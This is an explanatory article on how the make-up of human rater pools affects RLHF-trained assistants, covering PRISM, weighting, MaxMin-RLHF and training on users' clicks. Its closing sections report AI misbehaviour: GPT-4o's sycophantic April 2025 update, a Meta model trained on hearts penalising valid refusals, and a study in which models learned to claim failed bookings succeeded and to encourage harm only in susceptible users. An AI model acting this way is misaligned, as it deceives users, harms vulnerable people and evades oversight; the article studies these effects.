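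The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was choosing. Kirk and colleagues built an overall ranking from counts of how often each model's answer beat another's. Among Americans, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall position. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. People in different regions also asked about different things, and the topic strongly affected the rankings. The open model Zephyr ranked high in conversations about controversies and low in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

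People's preferences differed even when they asked nearly the same question. In one group of near-identical requests, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Groups this small can't show which beliefs go with which answers, but the differences within them suggest that the choice of topic doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Another experiment in PRISM measures how satisfied people are with a model that others chose. The researchers repeatedly drew a group of participants, selected the model that the group rated highest on average, and calculated how everyone else had rated that model. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a census-matched sample. Others were 100 people who were all men, all White, or all at least 45.

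Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, groups of men tended to make worse choices for the population than groups drawn from everybody. But groups of 100 White people seemed to make better choices for the American population on average than representative groups of 100 did, while leaving non-White people worse off. The average can rise in a mostly White population even when non-White people lose. For example, if 70% of people gain one point and the other 30% lose two, the average rises by 0.1. A developer who judged rater pools only by average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White group.

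No choice satisfied most people. Even the best model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25% if participants picked at random.

This experiment shows how the choice of raters affects which finished model is selected, but not how it affects training, which can exaggerate a small majority or erase it. It also measures what people like, and they scored refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" significantly lower than other answers. An assistant trained to maximize PRISM's scores would therefore learn to refuse less, including when it should refuse. The same would happen with a perfectly representative pool of raters who disliked refusals as much.

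### Training on PRISM's ratings

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to test models trained on PRISM's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. They trained one on everybody's ratings together and the other on the same ratings with a code for each person, so that it could adapt its answers to that person's taste. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one that received a written description of the user.

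Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two. They preferred the version that adapted to each person only slightly over the pooled version, which surprised the researchers. If who the raters were mattered greatly for what people want from an assistant, using a person's own preferences instead of a crowd's should have helped more.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reached the same conclusion when they reanalysed the original ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They tried to predict which answers participants would choose in held-out conversations. Adding information about the participant improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model without that information improved it by 1.11 points.

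These results suggest that a large, diverse pool already captures most of what can be learned about general preferences from this much data. They are weaker evidence that rater make-up doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they cared about length, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences precisely. An average over all conversations can also hide strong disagreement about a few. Neither study trained a model on a narrow pool, such as only men or only Americans, to compare with the diverse one.

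People may differ more about safety than about most topics. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were to them from 0 to 100. According to Chen and colleagues, safety averaged 80.5 with a standard deviation of 25, while factual accuracy averaged 88.7 with a standard deviation of 16. But few people in PRISM were trying to provoke harm, so the small gain from personalization mostly reflects other qualities.

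Both trained versions in PRISM-X became more sycophantic and verbose, and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits may be bad for them in the long term. Recruiting people from many countries did not prevent this, because they shared the same short-term tastes.

The researchers also ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but they predicted people's individual judgements much less well than those people's own repeated judgements did. They were also far more alike than the real participants. Researchers who want to know how changing the raters would affect an assistant can't yet save money by simulating them.

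### The opinions of finished models

Some of the best-known evidence comes from models that companies had already trained. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. It found that some models trained with human feedback leaned left, and that the models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after training on preferences. The training created disparities between English dialects, and between countries in how well the models represented their opinions, but it also improved performance in several languages.

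The comparisons don't isolate the raters' effect, because example answers, written instructions and other training also shaped the finished models. They therefore don't establish that the raters are to blame, though a pool of young, educated contractors might be expected to produce an assistant that answers like them.

A reward model can develop a political lean without being trained on raters' political preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models on matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements, and all of them favoured the left. New reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones, with explicitly political material removed, usually leaned left too. The cause could lie in pre-training or in subtler patterns in the true and false statements.

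The tests are also open to doubt, because an opinion poll makes the model choose from a list, which users seldom do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models give substantially different answers when they don't have to pick an option, when the researcher forces the choice in another way, or when the question is worded slightly differently. Answers changed again when the models could write freely. So even if a model's poll answers match a group's, that is a poor guide to how the assistant will treat that group in conversation, and an even poorer one to whether it will help them safely.

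*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through training to see when their stances on value-laden questions changed. Most of the change came from imitating example answers, and later training on widely used preference datasets hardly altered those stances. The same contractors wrote InstructGPT's example answers and ranked the model's answers, so they could have shaped its values mainly through the examples they wrote. A developer who recruits representative raters but leaves the example answers to a small team may therefore see little change in the assistant's values.

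The researchers found that the preference data had a weak effect because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the two answers differed strongly, training on preferences did change the model's stances. Raters can pass on a disagreement only if the answers they see differ in a way they disagree about. Ali and colleagues' raters saw some answers written from a patriarchal viewpoint and others that promoted equality, which gave women and men, or liberals and conservatives, something to disagree about. If the same people had chosen between two polite and nearly identical refusals, the resulting assistants would probably have been much harder to tell apart.

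## Correcting an unrepresentative pool

A developer whose raters differ from the target population can recruit other raters, give some ratings more weight, change how training uses the ratings, or ask a language model to imitate the people missing from the pool. Survey researchers have long experience with recruitment and weighting, so a developer would probably start with those two methods.

### Quotas and random invitations

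A developer using quotas decides how many raters to take from each group and turns people away once their group is full. PRISM's census-matched American and British samples show that a commercial supplier can recruit a few hundred people in set proportions. Quotas become harder to fill as the developer adds traits. Two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three levels of education make 120 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 would average about eight people per combination and probably have nobody in the rarest. The developer must also cap how many ratings each person supplies, because otherwise a group whose members rate more often would influence training more than its quota intended.

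For a volunteer project, the main drawback of a quota is lost work. If 89% of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers were men, as its small survey suggested, limiting men to half the pool would have meant turning away about 10,500 of them.

A quota fixes how many older people rate, but not which ones. For a probability sample, the developer draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers the population, and invites only those people. This sets k₁, the ratio for seeing the advert, to 1 in the earlier formula for how a pool differs from its population. People can still decline, fail the screening or stop early, so the other three ratios remain.

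Suppose that one invited person in 20 agrees to rate, and that each invitation costs $2 with reminders. Recruiting 1,000 raters then takes 20,000 invitations and costs $40,000. At 50 cents a rating, the same money would buy 80,000 ratings from crowdworkers. These prices are invented, but any developer with a fixed budget faces a similar choice between fewer ratings from a better sample and more ratings from a worse one. If the 5% who accept differ from those who decline, the pool may still be unrepresentative despite the extra expense. That expense is easier to justify for having a few hundred people vote on written rules than for collecting tens of thousands of routine comparisons.

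### Weighting the ratings

Weighting keeps every rating but lets some count for more. Each rater in a group gets the weight

w = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

In the earlier example, younger people prefer A, the angry message, 60% of the time and older people prefer it 20% of the time. The two groups are equally large in the population, but the pool has 900 younger raters and 100 older ones. If each gives one rating, 56% of the ratings favour A. A younger rater's weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and an older rater's is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted share for A is then 40%, which matches the population.

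During training, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its rater's weight. In this example, with β at 0.1, the assistant would give A 2% of the time instead of 92%, as it would if the population had supplied the ratings. The developer can also divide each person's weight by the number of ratings they gave, so that a few heavy contributors don't dominate.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of the result now depends on 100 people. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

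(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. An estimate from 360 equally weighted ratings is typically off by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000. That increase is small compared with the 16-point bias that weighting removes. But with only ten older raters in the pool of 1,000, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. One careless or malicious rater among those ten could then move the result by five points. Developers can cap the weights to prevent this, though a cap lets some of the bias back in.

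The population shares used for weighting depend on which population the developer has chosen. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants through Prolific for the company Profound. No census counts such users, so Zou multiplied the number of adults of each age and level of education by the share of them who use AI assistants, as estimated from published surveys. Suppose that 30% of adults are under 35, and that 60% of them use an assistant but only 30% of older adults do. People under 35 then make up 46% of users, and weighting a sample of users to the 30% in the census would shift it towards the age mix of people who don't use the product. Weighting by age and education reduced Zou's effective sample size from 1,999 to about 1,800, and also weighting by industry reduced it to about 1,300. A pool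 recruited without much effort to balance it, such as OpenAssistant's, would lose far more.

### When weights make the answer worse

The example so far assumes that the 100 older volunteers judge like older people in general. Suppose instead that they came from an online forum about harassment and are more cautious than others of their age. Only 20% of them prefer A, compared with 40% of all older people.

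| | Older volunteers are typical | Older volunteers are unusually cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Support for A among older volunteers | 20% | 20% |
| Support for A among all older people | 20% | 40% |
| True support in the population | 40% | 50% |
| Estimate without weights | 56% | 56% |
| Estimate with weights | 40% | 40% |

The weighted estimate is 40% in both cases because the developer's data are identical. In the second case, this is ten points too low, while the unweighted estimate was only six points too high. The pool had too few older people, and those it had were not typical of older people in general. These two errors partly cancelled out in the unweighted estimate, and weighting corrected only the first.

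Weighting therefore corrects only the differences between pool and population that the recorded traits explain. It assumes that people who volunteer judge like the people in their group who don't. Recording more traits can make this assumption more plausible, and a question about experience of threats would have helped here. But the DICES ratings show that people differ so much within demographic groups that weighting by age, gender and ethnicity will often change little. Weighting also can't correct for the effect of volunteering itself, because everyone in the pool volunteered.

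### A test of weighting with simulated raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple form of weighting. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, calculates the weights above, rescales and rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each rating that many times in the training data.

They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 people's labels for each tweet. From these they simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than the original labellers to find a tweet offensive, and half were more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They then made four training sets:

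| Training set | Labels per tweet from lenient raters | Labels per tweet from strict raters |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each set to predict whether a tweet is offensive, and compared its predicted probability with the share of the original labellers who had called the tweet offensive. With the unbalanced sets, the error grew as the two kinds of rater disagreed more, but with the adjusted set it stayed about as low as with the representative one. The models' yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate whichever set they were trained on, because if 80% of people find a tweet offensive and only 70% of a skewed pool do, the majority answer is the same.

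The gain in probabilities is more relevant to RLHF, because a reward model's scores encode the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another. But Eckman and colleagues tested classifiers, not chat assistants, and did no reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to an assistant's behaviour.

For hate speech, the adjustment did not help overall. The model trained on the adjusted set did about as well as those trained on the unbalanced sets, and when the raters differed moderately, the representative set itself gave worse results than the others. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the hate speech label, which made up only 17% of the original judgements. Many tweets had almost no such labels to begin with, so lenient raters could hardly apply fewer. When the researchers repeated the test on tweets that 40–60% of people had labelled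 as hate speech, there were signs that the adjustment worked. This matters for safety ratings because serious harms are also rare in most datasets.

The design favoured weighting because there were only two kinds of rater, the researchers knew which kind each rater was, and the people who took part were typical of their kind. Copying labels adds no information, so by the formula above, the 12 labels in the adjusted set are worth 8 separate ones. The researchers acknowledge that in real projects it is hard to know which traits affect the ratings, and that raters sometimes give false information about themselves. They advise developers to learn from social science which traits affect both who takes part and how people judge before deciding what to ask raters.

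### Training for the group that does worst

Even with perfect weights, the reward model learns only the population's average preferences, so its single score can fail a group whose preferences differ from that average. Some researchers therefore train the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

MaxMin-RLHF, from the same paper as the impossibility result for single rewards, does this in two stages. The ratings must be labeled by rater, but the method needs no other information about the raters, such as their age. In the first stage, the developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the ratings from its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The second stage trains the assistant. At each step,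 the method averages the current answers' scores under each group's reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing the raters. They created pairs of groups with contrasting tastes. When they fitted an ordinary reward model to both groups together, its accuracy depended on the mix:

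| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one ten to one, the reward model picked the smaller group's preferred answer less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When GPT-4 judged by the smaller group's standards, assistants trained on the reward model's scores beat the starting model only 45–46% of the time. Assistants trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat it 56–60% of the time, with no loss for the larger group.

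However, the researchers appear to have trained the MaxMin reward models on equal numbers of users from the two groups. The fairer comparison is therefore with an ordinary reward model trained on a 1:1 mix, which won 52–54% by the second group's standards. This reduces MaxMin's advantage to between two and eight points, and the test had only 50 requests, too few to measure such a gap reliably. The procedure sorted every simulated user into the right group after four rounds, but real people don't divide neatly into two groups.

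In the film-review experiment described earlier, MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This is the most persuasive case for the method because the text suited both groups.

When the groups want opposite things, finding the worst-off group means comparing their scores, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero. In the example of the angry message, younger people's votes imply that A is worth 0.41 more than B, and older people's votes imply that B is worth 1.39 more than A. Without a KL penalty, the assistant should give A often enough to make the two groups' expected scores equal. That is half of the time if the developer sets each group's average score for the two answers to zero, and 77% of the time if the developer instead sets the score of each group's less-liked answer to zero. The ratings fit both choices of zero equally well. *MPO* (2025) contrasts MaxMin-RLHF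 with training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, in which the developer sets the weights openly.

### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. They abbreviate it GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Their version minimizes

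max over groups g of L_g(π)

where L_g is the average DPO loss of the policy π on group g's comparisons. Each group starts with a weight. Whenever training draws a comparison from a group, it raises the group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with persistently high losses thus gain influence. A correction for size prevents small groups from losing out merely because training draws their comparisons less often.

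Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method requires a group label for each rater. The prompt also includes that label, so the assistant can learn to answer different groups differently.

In tests on artificial data, weighting groups by size did nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, while the robust method still reduced the worst group's error.

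In the main test, a 2-billion-parameter model learned to predict how people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered survey questions. The researchers treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and another answer, chosen at random, as rejected. Their method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The two groups that gained weight were those whose answers the model had predicted poorly before this training. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan, which had some of the largest samples. Weighting by size would have given their answers less influence. Pre-training can evidently disadvantage a group even when the pool includes plenty of its members.

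A high loss doesn't always mean that an assistant serves a group badly. If a group splits 60–40 on every comparison, no policy can get its average loss below 0.67, while for a group that splits 80–20 the minimum is 0.50. Training could keep adding weight to the more divided group even after its loss can't fall any further. The survey test avoided this problem by giving each country a single correct answer per question. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the goal may be overly cautious and may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances caution against average performance. They expect no significant advantage over ordinary training if the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

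### Protecting a harmful preference

Training for the worst-off group assumes that every group's preferences deserve protection, which is dangerous in safety training. Suppose 970 raters want the assistant to refuse to help with a poisoning and 30 want it to help. With an ordinary reward model and a weak KL penalty, the assistant would refuse almost every time. MaxMin-RLHF could put the 30 in their own group, since it sorts people by their choices. If both groups' preferences are equally strong and their scores average zero, training without a KL penalty would balance the groups by making the assistant help half of the time.

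An open volunteer project would be especially exposed. A few dozen people could agree to reward abusive answers, and voting alike would make them easy to detect as a group. Averaging would limit their influence to their share of the ratings.

The same feature can also protect people. People threatened by a former partner may be a small group that strongly prefers B, and an average would mostly ignore them. The ratings don't distinguish a minority that sees a danger from one that wants to cause it, so the developer has to. The developer can exclude some answers by written rule and apply the max-min goal only to the rest, or define the groups in advance by who could be harmed instead of letting the procedure find them. Both methods return much of the decision to the developer.

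### Modelling each rater

A developer can also put off deciding whose ratings should count by training a model to predict each rater's scores separately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues did this for toxic comments in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their model receives a comment, a code for the rater and the rater's recorded traits, and predicts the score that person would give. It works rather like a film recommendation system, which predicts one viewer's opinion from those of similar viewers.

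To judge a new comment, the developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly picks matching raters from the data, predicts each one's score, and combines the results. The jury can change with the topic, so that a jury for comments about a religion includes more of its members. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the verdict depended on the jury's makeup.

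On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 on average. Adding the raters' group traits reduced this error to 0.81, and then adding their individual codes reduced it to 0.61. Group traits alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The standard model was worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12 compared with 0.87 for White raters. The model with both additions reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

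The researchers then asked 18 people who moderate online communities to choose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries reversed the standard model's verdict on 14% of comments. The experiment shows that the choice of jury affected the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

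Juries have the same limits as weighting the raters. If a group has few raters in the data, each of them sits on many juries, and the system can't include people who never volunteered. Gordon and colleagues also built a classifier, not an assistant. A developer could use a jury's average predicted score as the reward in RLHF, but this would train the assistant to score well with simulated raters, and the assistant could exploit errors in the simulation as it could with any other reward model.

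### Rewards that adapt to the user

With a separate prediction for each person, the developer doesn't need a jury at all. A personalised reward model replaces the shared score r(A) with r(A, u), where u stands for the user, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, u) − r(B, u))

The assistant can then give different users different answers, so a user who likes brief replies gets them even if 90% of raters like long ones. But the system has no data on a new user and has to start from the pool's average, so an unrepresentative pool still determines the first answers that user gets. In PRISM-X, people only slightly preferred the version adapted to them over the one trained on everybody's ratings.

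Personalisation is safest when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. If a user who has always liked blunt replies asks for a message to a former partner, the assistant may write an angry one, because the former partner's preferences don't count towards that user's reward. Personalisation can also increase sycophancy, since the assistant learns what each person likes to hear. A developer could personalise style and keep one shared standard for harm, but the question of who sets that standard would remain.

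### Asking a language model to play the missing raters

If a group is missing and recruiting it is expensive, a developer may be tempted to have a language model answer in its place. Language models can match the average rater fairly well. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had several models judge the 350 DICES conversations that everyone in the American pool had rated. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with the share of 112 raters who had called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's correlation with that share was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was higher than the median rater's 0.51 but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three random raters.

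GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice about medicine, law, money or relationships. It was stricter than most raters in 21 conversations, usually when they involved stereotypes or the chatbot replied neutrally to a hateful remark. These errors were systematic, so more GPT-4 ratings would repeat them, whereas two random halves of the human pool agreed almost perfectly on average (0.95).

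Movva and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. For all ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, the correlation was within the range expected from random sets of raters. That range was wide, from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, so the check may have missed real differences. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models might do better.

To fill a gap in the pool, the developer needs a model that can judge as the missing people would, and matching the average is of little use for that. The usual method is to describe such a person in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this in September with 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a description of the rater, such as their ethnicity,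 gender, age or education. The study compared the probabilities each model gave the five ratings with the ratings of real people in that demographic group. Its similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for opposite extremes, and near misses score higher than distant ones.

Without a description, models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding one improved the match for every group in models that had only pre-training. In models further trained to follow instructions, which developers would normally use as judges, it improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. For Black raters, the score fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The larger drop equals moving another 30% of the probability one step away from the real ratings. For Black women, the score fell by 0.087. The gains and losses nearly cancelled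 out, so an average over all groups would have hidden them. Larger models responded no better to the descriptions than smaller ones.

The models seem to have acted on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are the differences for offensiveness in the models trained to follow instructions:

| Group described | How far the group's real ratings were from the average | How far the description moved the model's ratings |
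|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women in the data rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, but the models rated texts as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. A developer who used the models' ratings to make up for a shortage of women raters would train the assistant on a gender difference that was nearly absent from the human ratings.

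Each text in the study had only about six human ratings, so one group's ratings of a text might come from a single person, though the researchers checked that this didn't explain the main pattern. They also left out safety ratings, because DICES uses a different scale. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that prompts should not replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.

Simulation can also do worse than weighting while appearing more precise. A developer might have the same pool of 900 younger and 100 older raters, with older volunteers who are typical of their age group. Instead of weighting, the developer adds 800 simulated older raters, who prefer A 35% of the time, while real older raters prefer it 20% of the time. The pool now has 1,800 ratings, half from each group, but 47% of them favour A when the true figure is 40%. Weighting the 100 real older raters would have given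 a less precise estimate without this bias.

Training the model on real ratings may work better than describing a person to it. Li and colleagues used simulated raters, so their experiment can't show whether training on ratings reproduces a real group. The method would also need ratings from some of the people missing from the pool.

A more modest plan is to have a language model pick out the conversations that groups are likely to disagree on, and send only those to the few real raters available. Movva and colleagues also tried this with GPT-4. They asked it which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

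## Training on users' votes after release

After release, many of an assistant's real users rate its answers without pay, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing between two answers, or voting on a public comparison site. These ratings come from people the assistant serves, but the pool can still be unrepresentative because its members select themselves twice. They decide whether to use the product, and then whether to rate a particular answer.

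### From a click to a reward

A user's choice between two answers is ordinary preference data, so it works directly with the Bradley–Terry formula or DPO. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Developers can train a model to predict whether users will click thumbs-up and use its prediction as a reward, or they can use a method such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

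Meta has trained on a prediction of this kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart. The researchers labelled a million replies 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if they hadn't, and trained a reward model to predict the label. During reinforcement learning they combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both fitted to trained annotators' comparisons. They produced three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tried each on at least a million requests from randomly assigned users:

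| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues say the model earned more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their scores for both fell in the two versions trained on hearts. The replies also became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and ended conversations too early. Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. A more representative group of users giving hearts would not have prevented this if people of every kind give them when they leave.

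The effect on safety is more serious. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. In the example of the angry message, only the sender can vote, not the former partner.

### Who clicks

About 0.1% of Meta AI's replies received a heart. For the other 99.9% the label is 0, whether the user hated the reply, was quietly satisfied with it, or didn't know that the feature existed. The reward model therefore learns the product

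q × c

where q is the share of users who like the answer and c is the share of those who bother to click. Suppose that 60% of users like B, the calmer draft, and one in 1,000 of them clicks. Only 40% like A, the angry message, but it delights them, and one in 400 clicks. B then gets 600 hearts per million replies and A gets 1,000, so training favours the less popular answer.

Weighting the users who click by age or country would not correct this, because users' opinions affect whether they click. A developer could instead ask randomly chosen users for a rating. Some would ignore the request, but the developer would at least know whom it had asked and how many had replied.

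Other published figures are harder to turn into response rates. LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two unnamed models, announced on its second anniversary that it had collected more than three million votes and served "tens of millions" of pairings. If that means at least 20 million, visitors voted on fewer than about one pairing in five. The French government runs a similar site, for which *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes from more than 300,000 visitors. These numbers don't give a response rate either, because one conversation can contain several requests.

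Neither site has much information about who votes. compar:IA requires no account and collects no names or email addresses, so it has no demographic figures to publish. Teachers use it widely in schools and universities, and nearly a third of its requests concern science or education. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, which could completely change the pool of voters within a year. LMArena's public log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address. When OpenAI explained the best-known failure of training on users' votes, it gave neither a click rate nor a description of the people who click.

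### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27 OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On April 28 it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

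OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two explanations. OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

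Changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and each of three changes moves the total 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gives the same kind of explanation. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

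The update passed its tests partly because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different people, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward signal. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on that measure, so the result was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

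Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, clearer announcements of updates, and in some cases an early trial for users who volunteer. Those volunteers would be another self-selected group, probably with more enthusiasts than the ordinary user base, so the early trial seems the weakest of the promised changes. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to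 long-term satisfaction. The Project Lily documents leaked in 2026 describe contractors still working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weight of each training signal or results from a version trained without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the votes caused.

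### Unusual voters or ordinary flattery

Even if the clicks were mainly responsible, they alone wouldn't show whether people in general reward flattery or whether the users who click like it more than other users do. If 45% of users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, but click twice as often as the rest, about 62% of the clicks favour flattery. If 60% of users prefer flattery and everyone clicks equally often, the figure is almost the same, at 60%.

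The two examples need different remedies. In the example with unusual clickers, a random sample of users would show that most prefer honesty. In the example where 60% like flattery, even a perfect sample would show the same preference, and training with a weak KL penalty would still magnify it.

Some evidence suggests that people generally like flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as a sign that people may approve of answers that support their own biases, and as partial evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy. The paper adds that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from RLHF and how much was already in the pre-training text.

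PRISM-X provides better evidence because the ratings that made its models more sycophantic came from paid participants. Selective clicking can't explain that result, though people who take paid studies are still not a random sample.

Heart reactions from Meta AI users are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The people in these conversations may be unusually fond of warmth, or the situation may bring out that preference in anyone. Both causes probably contribute. Asking a random sample of users to rate the same replies would help to separate the two effects.

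### Learning whom to manipulate

An assistant that flatters everybody is easy to notice. Williams and colleagues studied a case that may be harder to notice, in which only a few users reward bad answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and had language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model with KTO on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then repeated the process with the updated model.

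The researchers first assumed that the model could win over any user by harmful means. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to click thumbs-down when told about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

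The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Most users were independent and rewarded sound advice, while a minority were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving properly with everyone else. The effect weakened little as the susceptible share shrank.

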